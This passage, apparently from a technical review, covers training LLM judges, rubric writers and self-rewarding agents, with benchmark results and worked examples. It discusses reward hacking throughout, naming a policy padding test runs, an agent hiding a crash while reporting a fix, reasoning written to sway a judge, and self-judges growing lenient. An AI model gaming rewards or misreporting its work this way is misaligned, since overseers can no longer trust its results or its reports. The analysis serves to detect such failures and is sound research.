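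This supports training the judge first, but it's weaker support for alternating, since the theorem compares the two phases with each other and not with simultaneous training. The theorem also depends on an assumption about the relative size of the two gradients, and it leaves out GRPO's subtraction of the group average, which would reduce the noise. It holds the stored rubric fixed, so it doesn't count the error from storing a bad one.

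Training order mattered in the experiments, but most of the average difference came from one measure. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% across ten measures of agreement with known preferences, and training the writer first reduced this to 72.4%. Precise instruction following on RewardBench 2 fell from 41.9% to 24.4%, which accounts for about 1.75 of the 2.4 points. Three other measures fell by more than 3 points, while ordinary chat rose by 3.8. Majority voting over five judgements shrank the average gap to 1.3 points. Removing the bonus for well-formed judgements lowered the average by 2.2 points, again mostly because of precise instruction following.

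Training the two together seems worthwhile. An earlier system that divided the work the same way but used only supervised training averaged 70.1%, and an untrained Qwen3-8B prompted to do both jobs averaged 58.9%.

### Scoring attempts separately, training on pairs

Rubric-ARM's judge compares two answers at a time, so comparing all attempts takes a lot of compute as groups grow. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the alternating schedule but has the judge score each answer separately. This creates two problems. Yes-or-no criteria produce many ties, and a preference pair records only which answer is better, not what score either should get.

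Rubric-ARROW breaks ties using the judge's confidence. For each criterion, it takes the probability that the judge answers "true", subtracts the probability of "false", and averages these margins using the criterion weights. In the date-parser rubric, readability has a weight of 1 out of 9. Suppose the judge passes both attempts on readability, A with a probability of 0.70 and B with 0.95, and everything else is equal. The attempts tie with yes-or-no marks, but their readability margins are 0.40 and 0.90, so B leads by $0.5/9 \approx 0.056$.

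Jiang and colleagues train the judge from pairs by scoring each answer several times and comparing every score with the other answer's average. Suppose the known winner gets 0.7 and 0.2, averaging 0.45, and the loser gets 0.4 and 0.2, averaging 0.30. The winner's 0.7 is above 0.30 and earns 1, but its 0.2 is below and earns 0. Both of the loser's scores are below 0.45 and earn 1. GRPO then lowers the probability of the judgement that gave the winner 0.2.

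Comparing with an average removes some of the noise. If the scores vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ around true values that differ by $\Delta$, the probability of a correct comparison is

$$J_n = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_s\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of scores per answer and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\Delta = \sigma_s$, this is 76% for one score per answer and 81% for four, and it can never exceed 84%. More samples average out the noise in the comparison score, but not in the score being rewarded.

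The rubric writer's reward is closer to Rubric-ARM's. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if the frozen judge scores the known winner higher when using the rubric on both answers. Long or repetitive rubrics have a penalty subtracted from their reward. Dropping the penalty lowered average accuracy from 73.1% to 72.3%.

The average rose from 69.3% before reinforcement learning to 73.1% after it. Jiang and colleagues don't include Rubric-ARM in their comparison, but its published average on the same ten measures is 74.8%, so scoring answers separately lowers accuracy slightly, or at least doesn't raise it. The tie-breaking works less consistently than they suggest. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, the margins resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly, against 63 for random confidence values. On IFBench, another such test, they resolved 68 of 115, against 67 for random values. Unlike random values,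 the margins left nearly all the already correct decisions unchanged.

### A model trained on its own judgements

Both of these systems need thousands of pairs with known winners. Yuan and colleagues instead had the policy grade its own answers. They trained its grading directly only in an initial supervised stage, and relied on it to improve along with the answers in later rounds. Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 method, kept training the model's grading as well as its answers. According to *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), it does this offline after a supervised warm-up, using batches of preference data that the model builds from its own scores.

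SERL does the same online, with comparisons instead of scores. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, for 24 judgements. An answer's reward is its share of the 24 wins. These shares also rank the answers, and a judgement earns +1 if the answer it chose ranks higher than the other, −1 if it ranks lower, and 0 if they tie. GRPO then updates the same weights on the answers and judgements together.

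The judge's reward measures consistency, so it can reinforce a mistake the judge makes repeatedly. Suppose A's date repair treats 1900 as a leap year and B's doesn't. The model judges the pair four times. It misses the mistake three times and picks A for its tidier code, and it catches the mistake once and picks B. If A ranks higher overall, the three judgements for A earn +1 and the correct one earns −1. Training then makes the model less likely to catch the mistake next time. If the model had caught it in most of the judgements, the same rule would have reinforced the right answer, so the method depends on the model judging that kind of pair correctly more often than not.

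On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general questions, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% in a few dozen steps. Answers became slightly shorter, unlike in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Without the judge's reward, the win rate was 54.5%, so most of the gain depended on training the judge. This is indirect evidence that the judge became more accurate, because the ablation measures answer quality, not the judge's agreement with people. Meta-Rewarding reached 54.7% in the same comparison, but Ou and colleagues had removed its supervised warm-up to keep out external training signal, so this is not a result for the full method.

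SERL also needed to control length. It ignores pairs whose lengths differ by more than about 20% and gives extra credit to the winner if it is shorter. Without these rules, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, instead of staying around 600.

Tasks with checkable answers can give a self-judging model some labels that don't depend on its own judgement. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes closed-loop critic refinement, which uses results from checkable tasks to improve the critic's judgement of tasks that no program can check. For the date parser, hidden tests show that A passes and C breaks an old format, so the team can label that pair without a judge. Training the critic on such pairs should make it better at spotting broken formats, but may not make it better at judging readability. A team that relies on this transfer should test the critic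 on readability pairs labelled by people.

*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) bases part of the reward on a checkable answer throughout training. The policy answers multiple-choice questions about audio recordings and writes out its reasoning. It makes eight attempts at each question, and a critic compares the reasoning in every pair of attempts while listening to the same recording. An attempt's reward is its share of wins, plus one point for the correct answer and one for the correct format. The critic is a frozen copy of the policy. Every 200 steps, the system replaces it with the current policy, unless the current policy answers fewer questions correctly than the critic does.

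That check is easy to run but weak. It uses only the eight questions in the current training batch, so it can catch only a large regression. It also tests whether the new critic can answer questions, which isn't quite the same as whether it can compare reasoning. The direct evidence on judging comes from four cases, and three people agreed with the critic's choice in all of them. In three of the four, the preferred attempt was also the only one with the right answer.

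### What goes wrong between refreshes

A preference model learns from attempts that an earlier policy made. Suppose that policy ran the tests at most twice per attempt, and the judge preferred attempts with more runs. The model learns to add 0.5 to an attempt's score for each run. Five rounds later, the policy has started running the same test ten times. The model scores this attempt 4.0 higher than one with two runs and gives it a 98% chance of winning, though a judge reading both would see no benefit in the extra eight runs. No early pair contradicted the rule because none included an attempt with more than two runs.

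A stale model can also miss differences that now matter. If every current attempt handles 29 February correctly and they differ only in how they treat time zones, a model trained on pairs that never involved time zones will score them almost equally. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about fixed criteria. Its method re-ranks the criteria every round, although it changes the software around the agent rather than the agent's weights.

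How quickly this happens depends on the preference model. Jiang and colleagues tested how reliable a fixed scorer remains under stronger selection by using several preference models to pick the best of a growing number of sampled answers to 100 prompts. The picks of two older models got worse beyond eight candidates, while Rubric-ARROW's stayed close to the best available. Xu and colleagues trained a policy through three rounds of DPO with a procedure that doesn't retrain the judge, and its average performance rose each round. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, going from one round of DPO to several raised the average on two chat benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.0 but slightly lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 80.7 to 80.3. So a few rounds with a fixed judge can work, though some skills may stop improving before others.

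Refreshing the preference model at every step can give the same attempt a high reward at one step and a low one at the next, so the policy's updates partly cancel. The harm comes from refreshes that change the order of attempts or the gaps between their scores. A refresh that adds 0.3 to every score has no effect on the updates, because GRPO subtracts the group average.

Frequent refreshes also make the training score hard to interpret. If the average jumps from 0.8 to 1.1 just after a refresh, the attempts may have improved, or the new model may score the same work higher. To find out which, the team can keep a few hundred old attempts and score them with each new version. With rewards based on shares of wins, the average within a group barely changes as the policy improves, so the team needs another measure of progress. AudioRSI's win term averages about one half however good the attempts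 are. SERL's reward averages about one quarter at most, because four answers share the 24 wins.

### How often to refresh

Fan and colleagues varied the refresh interval and measured accuracy on 1,000 audio questions from MMAU, a benchmark outside the training data. Training ran for at most 6,400 steps, which limited the number of refreshes.

| Steps between refreshes | Refreshes at most | Accuracy |
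| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 128 | 74.6% |
| 100 | 64 | 75.6% |
| 200 | 32 | 76.1% |
| 500 | 12 | 76.0% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 75.1% |
| No critic, only answers checked | 0 | 74.6% |

The middle intervals gave the best results, which fits the argument about stale and unstable critics. But each row is one training run, and with 1,000 questions the sampling error on each accuracy is about 1.3 points, nearly as large as the whole spread in the table. The interval of 200 was also chosen on the same questions. Anything from 100 to 500 steps probably worked about equally well for this model, and 50 may be too few.

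A run that used a frozen critic instead of the refreshed one reached 75.1%. Its accuracy nearly caught up with the refreshed run's around step 5,000, then stayed flat while the refreshed run's rose again. The frozen critic was also a different model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing the critic.

In some settings, refreshing the preference model makes no difference. *RLVP* (2026) tested agents on rules such as reading a file before overwriting it, in cases where every attempt at the task failed. A fixed program that checked the rule gave a useful reward in every run. A critic with the same weights as the policy did not, even though it caught every violation, and freezing it didn't help. The paper attributes the failure to false alarms on about 6% of attempts. So few errors could matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group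 of eight attempts that all follow the rule, there is a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. If there is exactly one, the standard deviation is small and the wrongly flagged attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. A new critic with the same error rate would cause the same problem.

So the team can measure when its preference model has gone stale instead of copying an update interval from another system. Each round, it sets aside some pairs from the current policy, collects the judge's verdicts on them, and counts how often the preference model agrees. If agreement falls from 78% to 69%, with 200 pairs in each round, the drop is about twice its standard error and the model probably needs updating. This check compares the preference model only with the judge, so it can't detect when the judge has become unreliable on the current policy's outputs. To detect that, the team needs people or tests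 to label some of the pairs.

### Old pairs, starting weights and human labels

The ablations in these papers vary other things, so the advice on these choices rests mostly on how the updates work.

Old pairs are worth keeping because they record mistakes the policy has stopped making. For example, Attempt D hid the crash by returning an empty value. After a few rounds no attempt does this, so the new pairs contain no evidence that it's bad. If a preference model fitted only to those pairs starts scoring such attempts higher, the policy can go back to making them. Xu et al. and Jiang et al. both use a new share of pairs in each cycle, but their pairs come from a fixed public dataset, so each share contains much the same kinds of answers as the last. When the pairs come from a changing policy, the kinds of answers change between cycles.

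The trouble with old pairs is that there are soon far more of them. Suppose that in 900 old pairs the attempt with more test runs won 70% of the time, and in 100 new pairs, where the extra runs are pointless, it won 30%. A model that only sees which attempt ran more tests will fit the pooled rate:

$$0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.66$$

The preference model will keep rewarding extra runs. Giving the old and new pairs equal weight brings this down to 50%. A model that can see the number of runs could learn both patterns, but only if there are enough new pairs to show the second. A sensible starting point is to keep all the pairs and draw half of each training batch from the latest round and half from earlier rounds, then adjust the split using agreement on current pairs. Old pairs need new judgements only when the rubric gains a criterion, because the stored verdicts can be reused when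 the weights change.

The team must next choose whether to continue training from the last version's weights or start again from the original ones. Continuing takes less compute, and Rubric-ARM does it from cycle to cycle. But if the team later finds 500 wrong labels, deleting them from the dataset won't undo their effect on the weights unless training starts again. For a small scoring network, starting again is the safer default, since the extra compute is usually minor compared with generating agent attempts. Teams with a large reasoning judge could continue in most rounds and start again after changing the rubric or cleaning up the labels. The choice doesn't arise in AudioRSI, because the critic is always a copy of the policy and inherits whatever the policy has learned, good or bad.

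Human-labelled pairs are the scarcest part of the training data, and the systems described so far use no standard ratio of human-labelled to model-labelled pairs. SERL uses no human-labelled pairs, while people labelled about 43% of the comparisons in Bai et al. They judged only helpfulness, so that share reflects how topics were divided between people and the model.

Mixing in a few human labels at random only slightly reduces the judge's bias. Suppose the judge picks the longer of two equally good attempts 80% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time. If people label 10% of the pairs, the preference model learns a rate of 77%. Lowering that to 65% would take human labels on half the pairs. The labels help more if people label pairs where the judge contradicts a hidden test or reverses its verdict when the order of the attempts changes. They help even more if the team uses them to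 correct the judge's instructions, as Jia and colleagues did, because that correction affects every later verdict.

Some human labels should be kept out of training and used to check each new version of the preference model. With 400 held-out pairs and accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, which is small enough to catch a bad update but too large to rank two good ones.

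## Training an agent on judged attempts

Once the attempts have scores, the team can train the policy on the scored attempts. This is harder with an agent than with a chatbot. The coding agents that Wu and colleagues trained took about 28 steps per attempt, and the raw record of an attempt can be too long for the judge to read. The usual update gives every step the same credit, whether it helped or not. On a hard bug every attempt may fail, and the tests alone can't show which failure came closest.

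### Ranking attempts with the same test result

Behavioral Self-Rewarding (Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is a way of learning from such failures. The policy makes eight attempts at each task, then acts as judge and compares only attempts with the same test result. Suppose attempts A and B on the date parser pass the hidden tests, and C and D fail. The judge never compares A with C, because the test results already rank A above C. It compares C, which repaired the function but broke another format, with D, which only hid the crash.

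The judge uses one rubric for failed attempts, which rewards progress towards the real bug, and another for passing attempts, which rewards efficient work that fixes the root cause. Both instruct the judge to ignore explanation style, length and confidence. In one published example, two agents tried to fix an indexing bug and both failed. The first edited the right class and wrote a test that raised the expected error. The second edited a parent class, caused a circular import and repeated itself while trying to fix it. The judge preferred the first attempt with the maximum strength of 3.

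In groups of up to four attempts, every pair is compared. Larger groups use a Swiss-system tournament, as in chess, which pairs attempts with similar numbers of wins. Eight failed attempts then need 20 comparisons instead of 28. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into scores, and a verdict of strength 3 counts three times as much as one of strength 1. The fit also penalises large scores, which stops an undefeated attempt's score from growing without limit.

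### From fitted scores to rewards

The fitted scores have no fixed scale, so the next step standardises them within the group. If attempt $i$ has score $s_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and sample standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$z_i = \frac{s_i-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad u_i = \text{sign}(z_i)\,\tanh\left(\frac{\max(|z_i|-\delta,\,0)}{\kappa}\right)$$

The threshold $\delta = 0.5$ sets attempts near the middle to zero. The function $\tanh$ flattens out towards 1, so extreme scores don't dominate, and the softness $\kappa = 0.5$ controls how quickly that happens. The method then takes only the attempts beyond the threshold, subtracts their mean $u$ from each, and divides by the largest absolute value that results. This gives a number $q_i$ between −1 and 1, with $q_i = 0$ for attempts inside the threshold. The final reward is

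$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q_i & \text{if the tests pass} \\ a_0 q_i & \text{if they fail} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } a_0 + a_1 < 1$$

The condition on the two amplitudes guarantees that every pass gets a higher reward than every failure. The main experiments use $a_0 = 0.15$ and $a_1 = 0$, so only failures get a bonus or penalty.

Take four failed attempts with invented scores of 1.2, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.2:

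| Fitted score | $z$ | $u$ | $q$ | Reward | Test-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.2 | −1.19 | −0.88 | −1 | −0.15 | 0 |

The training algorithm, LOOP, calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average of the other attempts' rewards from its own reward. The four advantages are therefore 0.20, 0, 0 and −0.20, whereas test results alone would have given four zeros. The update makes the best failure more likely. When some attempts pass, the bonus mostly changes how strongly the update discourages each failure. However, with one pass among eight attempts, the best failure can get a positive advantage of about 0.03. For the date parser, if the judge prefers C to D, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.15 and −0.15. C's advantage is then −0.47 and D's is −0.87, while without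 the bonus both would be −0.67.

Unlike LOOP, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would turn the four rewards in the table into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A bonus amplitude of 0.01 would give the same advantages, so capping the bonus would have no effect in a group where every attempt fails. That group's largest advantages, which come only from the judge's bonus, would also exceed the ±1 in a group of two passes and two failures. A team using GRPO can avoid this by keeping the bonus out of the division or scaling it down afterwards.

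The formulas give the mapping two other weaknesses. First, because the scores are standardised, fitted scores of 0.012, 0.003, −0.003 and −0.012 earn the same rewards as the scores in the table. The threshold removes attempts from the middle of a group, but not groups in which all the attempts are about equally bad. Second, the judge has to pick a winner every time. If only two attempts fail, the winner gets 0.15 and the loser −0.15 whether the preference was slight or strong.

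The second weakness appears when one attempt stands out. Suppose one of eight failed attempts scores far above the other seven, which are tied. It is the only attempt beyond the threshold, so the mean being subtracted is its own score, and the result is zero. The same happens in any group of five or more where all but one of the scores are equal. Real scores are rarely exactly equal, but a team copying the method should check for this case. It could average over the whole group instead, and give a bonus only when the unstandardised scores differ by some minimum.

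### What the bonus achieved

Qwen3-14B's gain on SWE-bench Verified at 400 steps (from 32.1% to 34.7%, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.0 points over three evaluation runs) also appeared on two other benchmarks. The same models went from 6.3% to 8.1% on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of 300 newer software issues. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command line, they went from 6.7% to 8.2%, or from 18 to 22 successes in 267 tries. All nine comparisons favour the bonus, but they aren't independent because they come from the same three pairs of models. The standard deviations cover repeated evaluation, not repeated training.

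The random-reward control used the 14-billion-parameter model at 270 steps. Random bonuses in the same range as the ranked ones gave 30.9% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for tests alone and 33.2% for the ranked bonuses. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three tries was 42.8% with random bonuses, 45.0% with tests alone and 46.6% with ranked bonuses. So the judge's rankings contained useful information.

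But some of that information may come from the reference patch. The judge is given this known fix, so it can favour whichever attempt edited the same file. The prompts ask about behaviour, and the method never computes similarity to the patch, but nothing prevents the judge from relying on it. Wu and colleagues report no run without the patch. Their results therefore support having the policy judge its own attempts when a solution is available, but don't establish that it could do so on a bug nobody has fixed.

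The other ablations are less conclusive. Rewarding only passes gave 32.0% and rewarding both groups gave 33.1%, against 33.2% for failures alone. Removing the threshold and the $\tanh$ gave 32.0%, and the threshold alone gave 32.6%. These differences are all smaller than the 1.4-point standard deviation of the main result. Using failures only is still a reasonable default because it takes fewer comparisons. Wu and colleagues also tried ranking a whole group at once and grading each attempt separately, but neither clearly helped in early trials, and they didn't tune either one.

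The agents' behaviour changed slightly in the intended direction. They looked at a relevant file before their first edit in 74.8% of attempts, up from 73.3%, and the rate of testing after an edit rose from 30.1% to 31.1%. The number of steps per attempt barely changed, so the policy did not learn to get better judgments by taking more steps.

The judging added about 20% to training time. Spending that time on more ordinary training would probably not have produced the same gain, because after 270 training steps with bonuses, the model beat the test-only model trained for 400. The team also cut the limit on each attempt during training from 50 steps to 40, since more than 95% of successful attempts finished in under 40. This improved performance and saved time.

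### Giving credit to individual steps

Behavioral Self-Rewarding determines which attempt deserves more credit but doesn't divide that credit among the attempt's steps. If C beats D, the update gives the same credit to C's sound repair and its careless change to another date format. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit by asking the judge which steps were responsible for each verdict.

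The agents train in AppWorld, a simulated environment where they write code to carry out errands across nine apps. GPT-5.4 writes criteria for each task and adds more after reading each attempt. It then marks every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable. With $p$ passes and $f$ failures, the attempt's reward is $(p-f)/(p+f)$. GRPO turns this reward into an advantage $A_i$, and the training uses no test results.

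The judge also cites the steps behind each verdict. If $p_j$ of the criteria citing step $j$ passed and $f_j$ failed, the step's quality is

$$Q_j = \frac{p_j}{p_j+f_j}$$

A step with no citations gets the average quality of the cited steps. The weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ when the attempt has a positive advantage and $1-Q_j$ when it has a negative one, so training reinforces the good steps of a good attempt and suppresses the bad steps of a bad one. Every token in step $j$ then receives the advantage

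$$a_j = A_i\,\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all steps together. Adding this up over the tokens gives $A_i N$, exactly what ordinary GRPO would have assigned in total. Dividing by $n_j$ means that a long step gets no more total credit than a short one of the same quality. No step can receive an advantage of the opposite sign to $A_i$.

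Gandhi and colleagues work through a logged seven-step attempt that failed three of its five criteria. Its advantage was still positive because the other attempts in the group did worse.

| Step | Passed criteria citing it | Failed criteria citing it | Quality | Share of the credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
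| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 14% |

The evidence behind these shares is thin. Steps 1 and 2 get the most credit because of a single broad criterion, for which the judge cited the first six steps. Step 7 gets more than steps 3 to 6, although the judge never cited it. Evidence this thin is typical, since the median step has one citation. The judge must also cite at least one step for every pass or failure, so when the agent fails to do something it should have done, the judge has to choose a step to blame.

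The untrained Qwen3.6-27B completed 69.4% of AppWorld's 168 ordinary test tasks. Training on test results raised this to 80.0%, and DRACO raised it to 85.3%, or 82.1% without step credit. On 417 harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, the untrained model completed 49.7%, compared with 59.9% after training on test results, 61.5% with DRACO and 59.3% with DRACO without step credit. The simplest version of DRACO, with a fixed rubric and no step credit, completed 60.5% of the harder tasks, only 1 point below full DRACO.

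The judge's opinions may have beaten the real test results because a test gives one bit per attempt, while the judge marks several criteria. The judge, GPT-5.4, also has knowledge that the policy may lack. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so the 5-point lead on the ordinary tasks is uncertain. They also never combined test results with step credit, so the comparison is not a reason to stop using tests.

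Step credit has an effect only when an attempt passes some criteria and fails others, because every step gets an equal share when the verdicts all agree. With the fixed rubric, the verdicts all agreed in 76% of attempts during training, compared with 48% when the judge wrote new criteria. That probably explains why adding step credit to the fixed rubric gained only 0.8 points on the ordinary tasks. Even when credit varies between steps, better results don't prove that the right steps got it. The team could check this directly by replacing a blamed step and seeing whether the attempt then succeeds.

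### The policy as its own judge

Both papers compare the policy's verdicts with those of a stronger model. Every ten steps, Wu and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 judge 200 of the pairs their policy had judged. They measured agreement by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible winners. An F1 score accounts for both missed and wrongly given labels. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. Guessing would score about 0.5 on balanced pairs, though Wu and colleagues call the agreement substantial. The policy kept improving anyway, perhaps because each attempt in a group of eight appears in five comparisons, which averages out some of the errors.

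Gandhi and colleagues had the policy redo 60,689 of GPT-5.4's criterion verdicts, using the checkpoint from the step before each verdict. The policy agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of them, compared with 72.0% for a judge that passed everything. The published error counts give a macro F1 of about 0.87 on the verdicts that both models returned. Agreement may be higher here because judging specific yes-or-no criteria is easier than comparing two failed attempts, but Gandhi and colleagues also used a larger and newer policy.

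In most disagreements, the policy passed a criterion that GPT-5.4 failed. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed (false passes), and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. The false-pass rate rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last, while overall agreement fell by less than 2 points. A team that monitors only overall agreement would miss this rise, because most criteria pass and false passes are a small share of all verdicts.

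Gandhi and colleagues argue that leniency is the safer error because it narrows the differences within a group without changing the order. That holds only if the judge is equally lenient with every attempt. Suppose one attempt fails two of five criteria and another fails one. If the judge overlooks both failures in the first attempt but catches the one in the second, the worse attempt scores higher.

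The policy was worse at writing criteria than at applying them. It produced about 21% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 wrote for the same attempts. GPT-5.4 matched only 43% of its own criteria across two attempts at the same task, so 100% isn't a realistic target, but the policy's rate was still only about half of GPT-5.4's. When merging the suggested criteria into one rubric, the policy kept 15.3 per group, while GPT-5.4 kept 6.3. Every attempt passed many of the extra criteria, so those criteria couldn't distinguish between attempts.

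Training with the policy as judge still worked fairly well. The judge used reasoning and passed a criterion only if three separate calls all passed it. The trained model completed 81.1% of the ordinary tasks, close to the model trained on test results, and judging cost $316 instead of $1,607. On the harder tasks it averaged 61.0%, but it solved only 36.9% of them in all three runs, compared with 40.4% for the test-trained model. A sensible compromise would be to have the stronger model write the criteria and the policy apply them, with regular checks on the criteria that the stronger model would mark as failed.

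### Pairs that differ at one step

Step credit depends on the judge's opinion of which action mattered. A more direct method is to change one action and continue the attempt from there. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent that predicts the applicable law, charge and prison term in Chinese criminal cases. The agent can search statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines. In one example, a defendant borrows a phone and runs off with it. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" leaves out whether the victim meant to hand over the property, which is what separates fraud from theft. The improved search includes that question, the borrowed phone and the defendant's flight.

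To build each pair, a model rewrites one search query in an attempt, and the agent finishes the attempt again from that point using the new search results. The two attempts are then ranked against the case's true judgment. An attempt with everything right ranks above one that gets only the prison term wrong, and both rank above one with the wrong charge or law. This produced 11,701 pairs of original and rewritten attempts, in addition to 9,143 pairs of ordinary attempts at the same case.

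The two attempts in such a pair are identical up to the rewritten query, so they should show the query's effect more clearly than two unrelated attempts do. But what the agent does next also depends on chance, and the 11,701 pairs include only rewrites that improved the result. Suppose the agent reaches the right judgment from that point 30% of the time, whatever the query. Then 30% of the rewritten failures would look like improvements even if rewriting did nothing. Because one of the rewriting strategies adds facts from the case, the preferred query would often be the longer, more factual one, even if the added facts didn't help. The team could avoid this bias by running the agent several times from each query and comparing the success rates.

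Yang and colleagues use a larger model to compare the winning and losing queries and write criteria, organised by search tool and type of error. They don't fit a preference model to the pairs. The system keeps criteria that give the winning queries higher scores on held-out pairs. That check can remove vague criteria, but not the bias from selecting lucky rewrites, because the held-out pairs come from the same pool.

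During training, a judge scores each query against the appropriate rubric. The attempt's reward combines the average of these scores with the accuracy of the final judgment. The Qwen3-8B agent averaged 61.5% across twelve accuracy and F1 measures with the query scores in its reward, and 59.9% after the same training without them. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the initial supervised training on successful attempts, which alone raised the average from 47.2% to 58.5%. The training runs were not repeated, so the 1.6-point gain is only modest evidence that the query scores help.

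GRPO receives one reward for the whole attempt, so a good query and a bad one in the same attempt get equal credit. Averaging the query scores also discourages exploration, because an uncertain extra search can lower the score of an otherwise excellent attempt. Giving each step its own credit would suit this system well, since the judge has already scored each query.

A coding team can use the same idea with attempt C. It restores the repository to the moment before C broke the other date format, substitutes a narrower edit and lets the agent continue. If most of ten continuations from C's original edit fail the tests and most of ten from the narrower edit pass, the original edit probably caused the failure. This takes more compute than asking a judge, so it is most useful for steps that the judge often blames.

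### What the judge should see

The three systems give the judge different information and use the true outcome in different ways.

| System | What the judge reads | True outcome in the reward | What gets separate credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | actions, shortened results, test outcome and reference patch | yes, and a pass always beats a failure | the whole attempt |
| Gandhi and colleagues | the full text of the attempt | no | each step |
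| Yang and colleagues | one query, the case and the history so far | yes, added to the query score | the whole attempt |

The judge should see the agent's commands and their results, because the agent's closing message is weak evidence. In attempt D, the agent might end by saying that it fixed the crash. The program does stop crashing, but only the edit shows that the agent did this by suppressing the error.

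Long results need shortening, which can delete the decisive line if done carelessly. Wu and colleagues use fixed rules wherever possible. They keep short outputs and command-line errors in full, and show only the beginning and end of a long file. A language model summarises whatever is still too long. They also add counts, such as how many commands the agent ran after its last edit and how often it edited a file without viewing it first. These counts take little compute and are hard to misread, but a policy could learn to improve them by running pointless commands.

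The test outcome helps the judge interpret the record, but once the judge has it, asking for a comparison between a pass and a failure adds little. It therefore makes sense to sort attempts by outcome first, which also limits the damage from a bad verdict. Yang and colleagues instead add the query score to the outcome score, which doesn't give this protection unless the query score has a small enough weight. With equal weights, an attempt scoring 0.4 on outcome and 1.0 on queries would beat one scoring 1.0 on outcome and 0.3 on queries.

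Even the strict rule guarantees only that passing attempts rank above failing ones. In a group where every attempt fails, what the policy learns depends entirely on the judge. The rule also preserves any mistakes in the tests. If no test covers the year 1900, a repair that handles that year incorrectly but passes the tests still earns more than any failure.

A reference solution makes judging easier, but it can lead the judge to underrate a good attempt that takes a different approach. If the reference changes the parsing function, an agent that correctly moves the work to a standard library may appear to be working on the wrong part of the code. The team should tell the judge that the reference is one acceptable solution, and should review some low-ranked attempts that edited different files from the reference.

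The agent's reasoning can show the judge whether the agent ran a check on purpose or succeeded by luck. In their criterion-writing prompt, Gandhi and colleagues tell the judge to look for mismatches between what the agent planned and what it did. But reasoning can also persuade the judge that a weak edit was careful. Rewarding attempts for how their reasoning reads encourages the policy to write reasoning the judge will favor, which would make the reasoning less useful to anyone who later investigates a failure. Wu and colleagues remove the reasoning before the judge sees the attempt. That looks like the better default for coding agents, since the commands, edits and test results usually contain enough evidence.

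None of the ablations in these papers varies whether the judge sees the reasoning, so the team should test this on its own data. The team can take a few hundred pairs in which one attempt passed the hidden tests and the other failed, remove the test outcomes, and have the judge compare the attempts in each pair with and without the reasoning. If accuracy falls when the reasoning is present, the reasoning is misleading the judge. If accuracy clearly rises, the shortened record is probably missing evidence, and the team should first try keeping more of the commands' output.

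## Measuring whether a round made the agent better

The training score nearly always rises during a round because the training algorithm changes the policy to raise it. It can rise even if the agent has only learned to run the same test ten times. To find out whether the agent improved, the team needs a reference score, measured on tasks the policy has never trained on.

### A measurement plan

The team should set the evaluation tasks aside before the first round. It should split tasks by repository, not by bug, because a policy that has trained on one bug in a date library has also learned something about the library's other bugs. Some of the evaluation tasks form a validation set, which the team uses after each round to decide whether to keep the new policy. The rest form a test set, which the team doesn't use until the end of the project.

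For bug fixes, the reference score can be the share of tasks whose hidden tests pass. For readability, it can be a win rate from a judge that the loop doesn't use, preferably one from another model family. People should check a sample of its verdicts, and none of them must ever enter the preference pairs. The judge's version should stay fixed. If the provider withdraws it, the team has to rejudge the earlier policies' attempts with the replacement.

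Each new policy should be compared with both the last accepted policy and the starting model. Suppose each round's policy wins 53% of comparisons with the previous round's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fifth round's policy should win 65% against the starting model. If it wins only 52%, the gains aren't accumulating. The judge's preferences may be cyclic, or it may favour whatever changed most recently.

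The judge should see each pair of attempts in both orders. A policy gets 1 for winning both times, 0 for losing both times and 0.5 for a split. The two verdicts count as one comparison because they concern the same attempts.

Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so each policy should attempt every task several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing this variation by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. A lower temperature changes the behaviour under test and can make the differences between tasks larger. Repeated attempts are enough for deciding whether to keep one policy, but claiming that the training method works requires repeating the training too.

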